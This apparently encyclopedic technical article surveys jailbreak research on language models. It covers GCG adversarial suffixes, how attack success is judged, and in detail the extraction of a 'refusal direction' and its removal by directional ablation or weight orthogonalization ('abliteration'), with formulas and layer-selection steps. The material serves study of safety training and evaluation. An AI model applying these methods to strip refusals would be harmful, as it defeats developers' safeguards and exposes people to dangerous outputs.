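# Jailbreaks built from refusal directions and sparse features in language models

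## Refusal training, suffix attacks and how success is measured

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a change to the model itself, that makes a chat model carry out a request its developers trained it to refuse. The first reliable automatic jailbreaks searched for strings of text and scored each candidate by the model's output. Since 2024, researchers have also built jailbreaks using the model's internal activations. They find the signal that produces refusals, either as one direction in the model's activation space (the refusal direction) or as a feature that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the activations. They then delete the signal or search for a prompt that suppresses it.

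### How chat models learn to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text, much of it from the internet and some of it objectionable. At this stage, nothing stops the model from continuing a harmful request with a harmful answer. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, so that it holds a conversation, follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

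*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods for training a model to recognize harmful requests and decline them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Direct preference optimization learns from the same comparisons without training a separate scoring model, and another variant has an AI model do the comparing. Developers also add datasets of harmful requests with suitable refusals, and they hire people to attack the model by hand so that the next round of training can cover what they find.

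The amount of refusal training varies widely between models. Meta put Llama 2 Chat through several rounds of manual attack and retraining. When Mazeika and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter version harmful requests without any attack, it complied 0.8% of the time. Mistral 7B Instruct, whose developers took no specific safety measures, complied about 46% of the time.

### The residual stream, and concepts as directions

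These models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is usually thousands long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of the token at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give the update in each layer as

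$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The attention step brings in information from the tokens up to and including position $i$. The MLP, a small network, works on one position at a time. Both only add to the running vector, which is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. Every layer reads from and adds to the same vector, so all later layers can use what an early layer writes there, unless an attacker erases it.

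Chat software wraps a user's request in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. A few of these markers come after the request and before the first word of the reply. Since a token can draw only on what precedes it, these are the first positions where the model has the whole request available, and Arditi and colleagues look for the refusal signal there.

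What would such a signal look like? Many researchers hold that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. They have found directions for sentiment, for truth, for humor and for the language a text is in. To measure how strongly a direction is present in an activation $x$, take a vector $\hat{r}$ of length one that points along it and compute the dot product:

$$x \cdot \hat{r} = \sum_j x_j \hat{r}_j = \lVert x \rVert \cos\theta,$$

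where $\theta$ is the angle between the two. Cosine similarity is $\cos\theta$ alone, the dot product divided by the length of $x$. It runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction). With $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$ the dot product is 3 and the cosine 0.6. Make $x$ ten times longer and the dot product rises to 30, while the cosine stays at 0.6. So the dot product gives the amount of the direction in the activation, and the cosine gives how closely the activation lines up with it.

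Neither number shows that the direction causes the behavior, because the two may only be correlated. To test for causation, experimenters have to add or remove the direction and see whether the model's output changes.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the baseline for attacks that ignore the model's internals. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) leave the harmful request unchanged and append an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens found by a search program.

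The search needs something to maximize. A complete harmful answer makes a poor target, since a request has many possible answers and each answer fits only one request. Zou and colleagues aim for an opening instead: a short phrase in which the model agrees and restates the request. (Aiming for a bare "sure" would be too little, because a suffix could obtain it by changing the subject to something innocent.) If $x_{1:n}$ is the prompt with its suffix and $x^{\star}$ is the agreeing opening, $H$ tokens long, the loss is

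$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}),$$

and the search tries to make it small. The bet is that a model which has begun by agreeing will carry on and deliver.

Tokens are discrete, so the search has to swap whole tokens rather than adjust the suffix gradually, as an attacker can with the pixels of an image. Even a short suffix allows far too many swaps to try them all, so GCG uses gradients to narrow the choice. It represents each token as a vector with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to this vector. The gradient gives an estimate of how every possible replacement would change the loss, without running the model on each one. The estimate is rough, so GCG uses it only to shortlist replacements for each position. It then picks a random batch of swaps from the shortlists, runs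 the model on each to get the true loss, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats.

An older method, AutoPrompt, is almost the same as GCG but chooses the position of the swap in advance at each step. GCG can make the swap anywhere in the suffix, which made a surprisingly large difference. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a single suffix meant to work on many requests succeeded on 35% of unseen requests with AutoPrompt and 84% with GCG.

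Suffix attacks are slow because each step changes one token and requires a whole batch of runs through the model. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor to produce one test case against a 7-billion-parameter model. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) counted an average of 256,000 queries and 17 million tokens per request. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, averaged 88 queries against Llama 2 but never succeeded.

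A lower loss also doesn't always mean a more effective suffix. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, point out that the loss is averaged over the tokens of the target opening. A suffix can do well on the later tokens but badly on the first, and the model then starts with an apology instead of the target opening. Among the suffixes they sampled during a GCG run, the one with the lowest loss did not succeed on the most requests.

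A suffix is universal if it works across many requests. To find one, Zou and colleagues summed the losses and gradients over 25 requests, adding a new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. A suffix is transferable if it works on models other than those used in the search. Suffixes found using the open models Vicuna and Guanaco worked on 47.4% of 388 requests to GPT-3.5 and 29.1% to GPT-4, but only 1.8% to Claude 2. All of these models date from 2023. Longer searches eventually hurt transfer because they overfitted the suffix to the models used in the search.

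### What the attacker can reach

Someone who has a model's weights can edit them and save the result. The edit then applies to every prompt, on any machine, without special software. They can also leave the weights unchanged and run code that modifies activations in the residual stream at run time, but this change lasts only while the code is running. An attacker who can reach a model only through a commercial interface can make neither change and can only send text.

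Attacks are usually called white-box if they need access to a model's weights and activations, and black-box if they need only its replies. These labels can mislead, because preparing an attack and delivering it may take different access. GCG needs the weights to compute its gradients, but it produces a line of text that anyone can paste into a chat window. An edit to the weights can't be delivered as text, which is why transfer to other models matters so much for suffixes but hardly comes up for weight edits.

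### Counting successes

GCG's measured success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat varies widely between studies, even when each uses a separate suffix for every request. It was 56% in Zou and colleagues' tests, 34.5% on the standard requests in HarmBench and 3% in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute the 3% mainly to JailbreakBench's harder requests and stricter judge.

All three figures are attack success rates (ASR). For $N$ test prompts $x_i$, each meant to bring out behavior $y$ from model $f$,

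$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y),$$

where $c$ is a judge that returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The requests come mostly from a few public collections. AdvBench, by Zou and colleagues, has 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly. It is repetitive, and Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviors in it. Their collection, HarmBench, has 510 behaviors. Of these, 200 are plain text requests like those in AdvBench, and the rest involve copyrighted text, supporting context or images. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviors, 55 of them new, and pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic to detect models that refuse everything.

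The oldest way to measure whether an attack succeeded is to check the reply against a list of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reproduces the list in use since GCG: apologies, "I cannot", "As an AI", and the words "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". A reply that contains none of these phrases counts as a successful attack.

In a hypothetical example, a library's chat model refuses to reveal the endings of detective novels. An attacker asks who the murderer is in an invented novel, *The Glass Ferry*, and attaches a suffix. The model replies, "Here is the murderer in *The Glass Ferry*", repeats this twice, and drifts into the history of river crossings. The reply contains nothing on the list of refusal phrases, so phrase matching records a success, although the attacker has learned nothing. A judge that checks the reply against the request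 finds no murderer named and records a failure. Phrase matching can also miss a successful attack. If the model names the ferryman's sister but adds "Sorry to spoil it", phrase matching counts the apology as a refusal. Zhou and colleagues collected real replies with these faults, including some that repeat the request without answering it and some that agree and then change the subject.

Safety classifiers are models trained to label text as harmful or harmless. The best known is *Llama Guard* (2023), a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks through Chain of Thought* (2024) describes it as classifying prompts and replies as separate tasks under six headings, from violence and hate to criminal planning. Such a classifier would correctly label the rambling reply about ferries harmless. But Mu (2026) notes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that harmful text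 is not the same as a fulfilled request. A toxic reply may ignore the question, and a dangerous answer may use neutral language. Arditi and colleagues therefore report two scores, one from phrase matching and one from the later Llama Guard 2.

The HarmBench classifier tests most directly whether a reply carries out the harmful behavior requested. It is a Llama 2 13B model, fine-tuned on GPT-4's judgments, that takes a description of the behavior and the reply as input. The reply must be a clear and more than minimal instance of that behavior, so merely discussing it or producing other harmful content doesn't count. A real attempt counts even if it contains mistakes, because the aim is to measure whether the model complies separately from how capable it is. Mazeika and colleagues tested several judges on random harmless paragraphs unrelated to the request. Their classifier was right on 98.0%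 of them, while phrase matching was right on only 28.2% and labeled most of them successful jailbreaks.

Agreement with human labels, in percent, depends on who assembled the replies:

| Judge | HarmBench validation set | JailbreakBench judge test | JailbreakQR (Mu's test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 69.9 | 56.0 | – |
| Llama Guard | 66.9 | 72.0 | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | – | 87.7 | – |
| GPT-4 with a judging prompt | 88.4 | 90.3 | – |
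| HarmBench classifier | 93.2 | 78.3 | 88.3 |

The HarmBench classifier does best on its makers' own data. Much of its low score in the JailbreakBench test comes from false alarms on the 100 benign examples among the 300. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found it the closest to human labels of four judges, with 82% and 90% accuracy in two settings, so it is a decent judge. Phrase matching is a bad judge, but researchers still use it because it is free and instant. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses phrase matching as its main measure on about 215,000 replies and also reports results from a language-model judge.

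A judge's errors feed straight into the ASR. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected figure as

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Put in the error rates from the JailbreakBench test and suppose an attack really works 10% of the time. Phrase matching would report about 67%, and JailbreakBench's chosen judge, Llama-3-70B, about 20%. The benign examples in that test probably exaggerate the gap, but the direction of the error is clear, and Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, also found that existing measures overstate success compared with human judgment.

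*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results, with four automatic judges, including the HarmBench classifier, doing little better than chance against human labels. But the human labelers saw only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result suggests that judges are unreliable on borderline replies, but it is much weaker evidence about their accuracy over a whole evaluation.

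Attackers also differ in how many tries they make. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which GCG got one reply per request while a rival method got 392 and kept the most promising. If a single try works 1% of the time, at least one of 392 independent tries works with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B Chat harmful requests without any attack, sampled 50 replies to each, and found at least one success for 83% of the requests. Zou and colleagues' transfer rate on GPT-3.5 rises from 47.4% to 86.6% when a request counts as broken if any of several suffixes works. HarmBench, and later Arditi and colleagues, take only the model's most probable reply to each test prompt, so repeated sampling cannot raise their success rates.

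## Finding the refusal direction and removing it

The attack by Arditi and colleagues uses one vector per model. They compute the vector from a few hundred prompts and remove the component of the model's activations that lies along it. The model then answers most of the harmful requests it used to refuse. Steering a model by adding a vector to its activations was already a familiar technique, and a few researchers had tried it on refusal, with mixed results.

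### Earlier attempts to steer refusal

Panickssery (2023), in *Red-teaming language models via activation engineering*, proposed testing models by subtracting a "refusal vector" from their activations. Panickssery reasoned that if a small change to the activations produces a behavior, some prompt can probably produce it too, so a model that withstands such changes offers a stronger guarantee of safety. One commenter asked how to calibrate the test, since nobody knows how much clever prompting a change of a given size corresponds to. Panickssery built the vector from questions with two answers, one declining and one responding, and subtracted it from the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The effect was clearest between layers 10 and 20. The model gave opinions on political parties and said it wanted to take over the world. These were sample replies, mostly to questions about opinions and feelings,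 and Panickssery did not measure a success rate.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, then measured the effect. Their vector for a behavior is

$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in\mathcal{D}} \left[a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n)\right],$$

where $p$ is a question with two options, $c_p$ is the letter of the option that shows the behavior, $c_n$ is the other letter, and $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$ on that letter. On Llama 2 13B Chat, subtracting the refusal vector lowered the average probability of the refusing option from 0.78 to 0.56, and adding it raised the probability to 0.86. Open-ended answers hardly moved. GPT-4 rated how much refusal the 7B model's written replies showed, on a ten-point scale, and the averages were 4.60 with the vector subtracted, 4.62 without steering and 4.62 with it added.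 The vector changed which option the model picked but not what it wrote, and an attacker needs the model to write.

Wang and Shu (2023), in *Trojan Activation Attack*, had more success with written replies. They compared a chat model's activations with those of a "teacher" model that lacks safety training, averaged the differences over many prompts, and added a multiple of the average at one of the middle layers. Refusals of AdvBench requests fell from 81.9% to 1.7% on Vicuna 7B, close to the 2% that GCG achieves. On Llama-2-7B-Chat they fell only from 75.6% to 48.3%, compared with 16% for GCG. These figures come from phrase matching and look imprecise even before the attack, since they have the unmodified Llama 2 refusing only three quarters of harmful requests, whereas by the HarmBench classifier's count the same model complied 0.8% of the time. Wang and Shu also concede that the replies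 may have little practical use. When asked for code to write spam emails, the steered model produced poor code.

The work that introduced representation engineering, the broader program of reading and controlling models through directions for high-level concepts, had come close to this result. It extracted directions for harmfulness from Vicuna 13B, and adding one raised the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points, but it did not report removing refusal. The comparison comes from *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the post in which Arditi, Obeso and their co-workers announced their result two months before the paper.

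The team originally planned to find the circuit behind refusal, meaning the particular attention heads and neurons that produce it. In an earlier project, *Refusal mechanisms* (2023), Arditi and Obeso had found a small set of attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat that could make the model refuse harmless requests. But when they disabled those heads on harmful requests, the model still refused, so other parts of the network must also be able to trigger refusal. Arditi reported in a comment that subtracting the average signal the heads sent did suppress refusal. The signal mattered more than the particular heads that produced it, so the team gave up on the circuit and studied the signal directly.

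### Extracting one vector

Arditi and colleagues start with 128 harmful instructions, drawn from AdvBench and similar collections, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. They run the model on each and record the residual stream at every layer, at each of the template tokens that follow the request. Let $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ be the activation for instruction $t$ at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$. The two averages are

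$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t),$$

and the difference in means is

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}.$$

Averaging cancels most of the differences between individual prompts, such as their topics, and keeps what separates the two groups. The vector's direction shows which way the groups differ, and its length shows how far apart they are. Below, $\hat{r}$ is the same vector scaled to length one.

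Each pair of layer and position has one such vector, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens after the request has 160 candidates. Most are useless as attacks. An early layer, for instance, may not yet represent what the user is asking for. To choose among the candidates, Arditi and colleagues test each one on a separate validation set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

Writing out full replies for every candidate would be slow, so they look only at the first word. Refusals tend to start in the same few ways, often with "I". Let $P$ be the total probability that the model gives to such openings. The refusal metric is the log-odds

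$$\log\frac{P}{1-P},$$

which is above zero when the model is more likely than not to begin with one of them. The chosen candidate is the one whose removal brings this number lowest on harmful prompts, provided it passes three checks:

- Adding the vector to harmless prompts must push the metric above zero. A vector that cannot cause refusal fails this check.
- Removing it must barely change the model's next-word probabilities on harmless prompts (a KL divergence, the usual measure of the gap between two distributions, below 0.1).
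- It must come from the first 80% of the layers. Close to the output, an attacker could simply stop the model from producing the word "I", which would say little about how the model decides to refuse.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the selected direction comes from layer 14 of 32. Panickssery and colleagues, who built their vector from different data, had found steering most effective at layer 13 of the same model.

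The post also plots the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The first component alone separates harmful from harmless prompts, and from some layer onward it coincides with the difference in means. This separation alone is weak evidence about refusal, because AdvBench and Alpaca also differ in topic and style. Changing the activations provides stronger evidence.

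### Adding, ablating and editing the weights

Activation addition adds the chosen vector at the layer it came from, at every token position:

$$x' = x + r.$$

Arditi and colleagues cause refusals by adding the vector at its original length. At the position where they measured the vector, this moves the average harmless activation to the average harmful one.

To remove refusals they use directional ablation,

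$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x,$$

at every layer and every position. Here $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ is the dot product, the amount of the refusal direction in $x$. Multiplying $\hat{r}$ by that amount gives the component of $x$ along the direction, and the formula subtracts it.

A residual stream with only two dimensions makes this easy to check by hand. Take $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, and $x = (5, 10)$. The dot product is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 10 = 11$, so the component along $\hat{r}$ is $11 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (6.6, 8.8)$. Ablation leaves

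$$x' = (5, 10) - (6.6, 8.8) = (-1.6, 1.2).$$

The dot product of the result with $\hat{r}$ is $-0.96 + 0.96 = 0$, so nothing is left along the refusal direction. The part of $x$ perpendicular to $\hat{r}$ is unchanged. A real model has thousands of dimensions instead of two, and ablation removes only one.

Subtracting $r$, as earlier steering work did, can push harmless prompts outside the normal range. Suppose the activation above comes from a harmful prompt and has 11 units of the direction, a typical harmless prompt has 1 unit, and $r$ is 10 units long. Subtracting $r$ brings the harmful prompt down to 1, as the attacker wants, but it also brings the harmless prompt down to −9, where no ordinary prompt lies. Ablation brings both to 0. When Arditi and colleagues compared the two methods, subtraction disturbed the model's ordinary text more. Arditi says that some features behave as if they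 were either on or off, and that deleting such a feature is a better way to turn it off than pushing it in the negative direction.

The same weakness affects addition. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that adding a fixed vector takes no account of how much of the behavior is already present, so the same dose can have different effects in different contexts. The version in the April post avoided this. It set the component along $\hat{r}$ to its average on harmful prompts, whatever it had been before:

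$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x + \bar{p}\,\hat{r},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is that average.

Weight orthogonalization makes the ablation permanent. Every part of a transformer that writes to the residual stream does so through an output matrix $W$, and the edit replaces each of these matrices with

$$W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W.$$

The edited matrices are the token embedding, the positional embedding if the model has one, and the output matrices of all attention and MLP layers. Any bias vectors added to the outputs must be edited the same way. The term subtracted from each matrix has rank one, meaning it is the product of a single column and a single row. Hobbyists call the procedure abliteration.

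The edit has exactly the same effect as ablation at every layer. An activation in the residual stream is the sum of everything written there so far, which is the embedding plus the output of each layer:

$$x = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_k, \qquad c_j = W_j t_j,$$

with $t_j$ standing for whatever the component computed just before its output matrix. Ablation multiplies $x$ by the matrix $I - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}$. Since multiplication distributes over a sum,

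$$(I - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top})\,x = \sum_j (I - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top})\,W_j t_j = \sum_j W'_j t_j.$$

Deleting the direction from the total is therefore the same as deleting it from every contribution, which is what the edited matrices do. The two methods also give each component the same input from the stream, which matters because $t_j$ depends on that input. Both start from the same ablated embedding, so the first layer reads the same input and adds the same output, and the argument repeats for each layer after it.

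In the two-dimensional example, suppose $(5, 10)$ is the sum of an embedding $(2, 1)$ and an attention output $(3, 9)$. Ablating each separately gives $(0.8, -0.6)$ and $(-2.4, 1.8)$, which add up to $(-1.6, 1.2)$, the same result as ablating $(5, 10)$ directly.

This may also explain why the method succeeds where disabling attention heads failed. If many components can signal refusal, an attacker who disables them one by one has to find them all. Orthogonalization stops every component from writing to the direction, so the attacker doesn't need to know which ones matter.

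### Tests on 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested refusal directions on 13 chat models from five families, using a separate vector for each model. The models were Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion).

Without intervention, the 13 models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Ablating the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals on every model. Llama Guard 2 also labeled far more of the replies unsafe, so the models had not simply broken down into gibberish.

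For the reverse test, they added the vector on 100 harmless Alpaca instructions that the models normally answer, and the models began to refuse those as well. The refusals in the April post include invented reasons. Asked why gamification matters in education, Gemma 7B replied that gamification is not appropriate for educational purposes and can be addictive. Asked for five books on machine learning, it declined, saying that a list might be unethical and harmful. So adding the vector leads the model to write a whole refusal suited to the topic, not just an opening apology.

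Ablating the direction shows that the models need it to refuse, at least on these requests, and adding it shows that it is enough to make them refuse. The attention heads from the earlier project had passed only the second test.

The selection procedure favors vectors that pass both tests, since it scores candidates on whether they remove refusal and rejects any that cannot cause it. But it uses separate prompts and looks only at the first word of the reply, so it did not guarantee that the chosen vector would work on full replies to new requests. It also did not guarantee that all 13 models would have such a vector.

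This method is still used on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes the refusal direction in the same way, as a difference in means, then adds it to or removes it from the activations of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. It reports the intended changes in both multiple-choice and open-ended replies.

### Comparison with GCG

To compare their method with other attacks, Arditi and colleagues orthogonalized the weights of six models, tested them on the 159 standard requests in HarmBench's test set, and scored the responses with the HarmBench classifier. The table gives attack success rates in percent. GCG appears twice, once with a new suffix for each request and once with a single suffix optimized over many requests. The GCG figures come from HarmBench's own runs. Those runs, like the ones in the first column, used each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions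 that come before the user's message.

| Model | Edited weights, default system prompt | Edited weights, no system prompt | GCG, one suffix per request | GCG, one suffix for many requests | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 | 73.3 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 | 75.5 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 | – | – | 8.5 |
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
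| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 |

On Qwen 7B, the gap between 79.2% and 79.5% is less than one request out of 159. This is a strong result for the weight edit, which was made once from prompts outside the test set, while GCG ran a new search for every request. The single-suffix version of GCG is a closer comparison because its suffix is also found in advance, and the edit beats it on both Qwen models where the two were compared.

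The edit is much less effective on Llama 2 with the default system prompt, where it does about as well as the single suffix and clearly worse than GCG with a suffix for each request. Without the system prompt, its success rate on Llama-2 7B rises from 22.6% to 79.9%, and its rates on the larger models rise by more than 50 points.

Arditi and colleagues suggest that the edit removes the refusals the model learned in training but leaves it able to follow instructions, including the explicit instruction in Llama 2's default system prompt to avoid harmful content. Qwen's default prompt is much shorter and gives no such guidance, which would explain why dropping it makes little difference.

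Llama 2 may also be unusually sensitive to its system prompt. Panickssery and colleagues note that Meta trained these models to adapt their replies to it, and their multiple-choice test on the 13B model shows a similar pattern. A system prompt that encouraged refusal raised the probability of the refusing option from 0.78 to 0.95. When they also subtracted the refusal vector, the probability was 0.82, still higher than with no prompt and no steering. In both experiments, an explicit instruction at least partly compensated for the signal that the attacker had removed.

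HarmBench specifies the default system prompt, which makes sense for a model behind a commercial interface, where the provider controls the prompt. An attacker who has edited the weights runs the model on their own machine and can leave the prompt out, so 79.9% is the realistic figure for that attacker. It should not be compared with GCG's 34.5%, because GCG was tested with the system prompt and would probably also do better without it. Under equal conditions, the Llama 2 results favor GCG with a separate suffix for each request, provided the attacker has enough compute for the searches.

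### Cost

At the 20 minutes per test case that Mazeika and colleagues needed for a 7-billion-parameter model, searching for jailbreaks for 159 requests would take 53 hours on an A100. Finding the refusal direction requires only forward passes, in which the model reads prompts without computing gradients. Arditi and colleagues estimate that jailbreaking a 70-billion-parameter model this way costs less than $5, with no added cost for each further request.

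Fine-tuning is the more obvious way for someone with the weights to remove refusal, and earlier research had shown that a little further training on harmful examples is enough. But those examples must pair harmful requests with harmful answers, which somebody has to write or get from another model. Finding the refusal direction takes only the requests, because the model already has the knowledge to answer them. Removing the direction also leaves scores on standard capability tests nearly unchanged.

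The team thought that publishing added no new risk. Anyone who wanted to jailbreak these models could already fine-tune them, and their developers had also released the base versions, which never had safety training. In a later comment on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the project's supervisor admitted misjudging the demand. By then Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, three of them with more than 100,000 downloads each. The supervisor guessed that people chose the method because it is easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because others wrote good libraries and tutorials for it, but maintained that jailbroken open models would have been available either way.

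### What the direction might represent

Nobody in the project claimed to know what the vector represents. The April post says that "refusal direction" is a convenient label and that the vector may represent harm, danger, or something people have no name for.

It is unclear whether the vector represents harmfulness or refusal. The harmful prompts both request something harmful and get refused, so a difference in means captures at least these two properties. The interventions don't separate them either. If the vector represented harmfulness, removing it would stop refusals because the model would no longer detect the harm, and adding it would make the model treat a question about gamification as dangerous. Gemma's invented reasons fit that reading well, but they would also fit a vector that represents refusal, since a model pushed into refusing has to give some reason.

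*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* sorts prompts from a single dataset by whether the model refused them, then averages over each group. This brings the vector closer to refusal itself, although the refused prompts are presumably still more harmful on average.

Arditi and colleagues found that the refusal direction is already present in base models, before any chat training, where it separates harmful from harmless text. Base models have not yet learned to refuse, so the direction can hardly be an instruction to refuse at that stage. Perhaps safety training attaches refusal to a distinction the model already draws. That would fit with the steering results of Panickssery and colleagues, whose vectors from the base version of Llama 2 also worked on the chat version. It might also help explain why the search for a refusal circuit made so little progress, if fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing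 mechanisms.

Arditi and colleagues do not know how the model computes the refusal direction from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into a written refusal. They say their method of extracting the direction relies on heuristics and is probably not the best available, and they present the result as proof that such a direction exists. They tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters and make no claim about larger or proprietary models.

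Ablating a single direction is enough to stop most refusals, but ablating other directions might do the same. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and *Minionese* (2026) describes later experiments that separate a model's representation of harm from its signal to refuse.

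## What removing refusal does to the rest of the model

Weight orthogonalization affects every prompt, harmful or not. It largely preserves performance on the most common benchmarks, but less so on harder tests, and it changes the attitudes that models show in their answers. Its supporters overstate its precision when they call it surgical, meaning that it removes refusal and leaves everything else alone.

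### Benchmark scores before and after

Arditi and colleagues tested all 13 of their models before and after the edit. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, ARC of school science questions, and GSM8K of multi-step grade-school math problems. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The table shows accuracy in percent, before → after, for the largest model of each family and for Qwen 7B.

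| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
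| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 51.7 → 52.0 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

Most changes on the first three tests are too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception is Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K. Yi 34B also lost a little on MMLU.

TruthfulQA scores fell on all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models refuse, so a model without safety guardrails may well answer differently. One of their examples is a question about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B replies that the government does not lie about this and that no conclusive evidence links UFOs to aliens. The edited model says there is no definitive proof, then lists reasons why governments might hide the truth.

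The original model answered the question by correcting it, not by refusing, and the edited model no longer made the correction. If that example is typical, the edit also makes a model less likely to contradict its user, which is a loss even for people who never ask for anything harmful.

Choosing the refusal direction more carefully does not seem to prevent this loss. One widely downloaded edit of Qwen3.5-27B, which uses a direction from a layer fixed in advance and no screening of candidates, scores 51.3% on TruthfulQA, compared with 58.4% for the original model. Using the full selection procedure of Arditi and colleagues on the same model raises the score only to 52.2%. The procedure removes refusal more thoroughly: the resulting model refuses none of 39 harmful prompts, while the cruder edit refuses seven. But the procedure checks for side effects only on harmless everyday instructions,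 and TruthfulQA's questions are more like the ones that models refuse.

Multiple-choice scores can also miss small changes in how a model writes. Cross-entropy loss is more sensitive because it measures how improbable each word of a text is according to the model. On replies that the original Llama-3 8B had written to harmless instructions, directional ablation raised the loss the least, from 0.195 to 0.213. Fine-tuning the model to comply raised it to 0.273, and subtracting the refusal vector raised it to 0.441.

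### Harder tests and other tools

MMLU scores are similarly stable in newer models. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports scores for six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on a sample of 1,000 questions. Ablating the refusal direction changed the score by less than one point for five of the models and lowered it by 2.1 points for Qwen3-32B.

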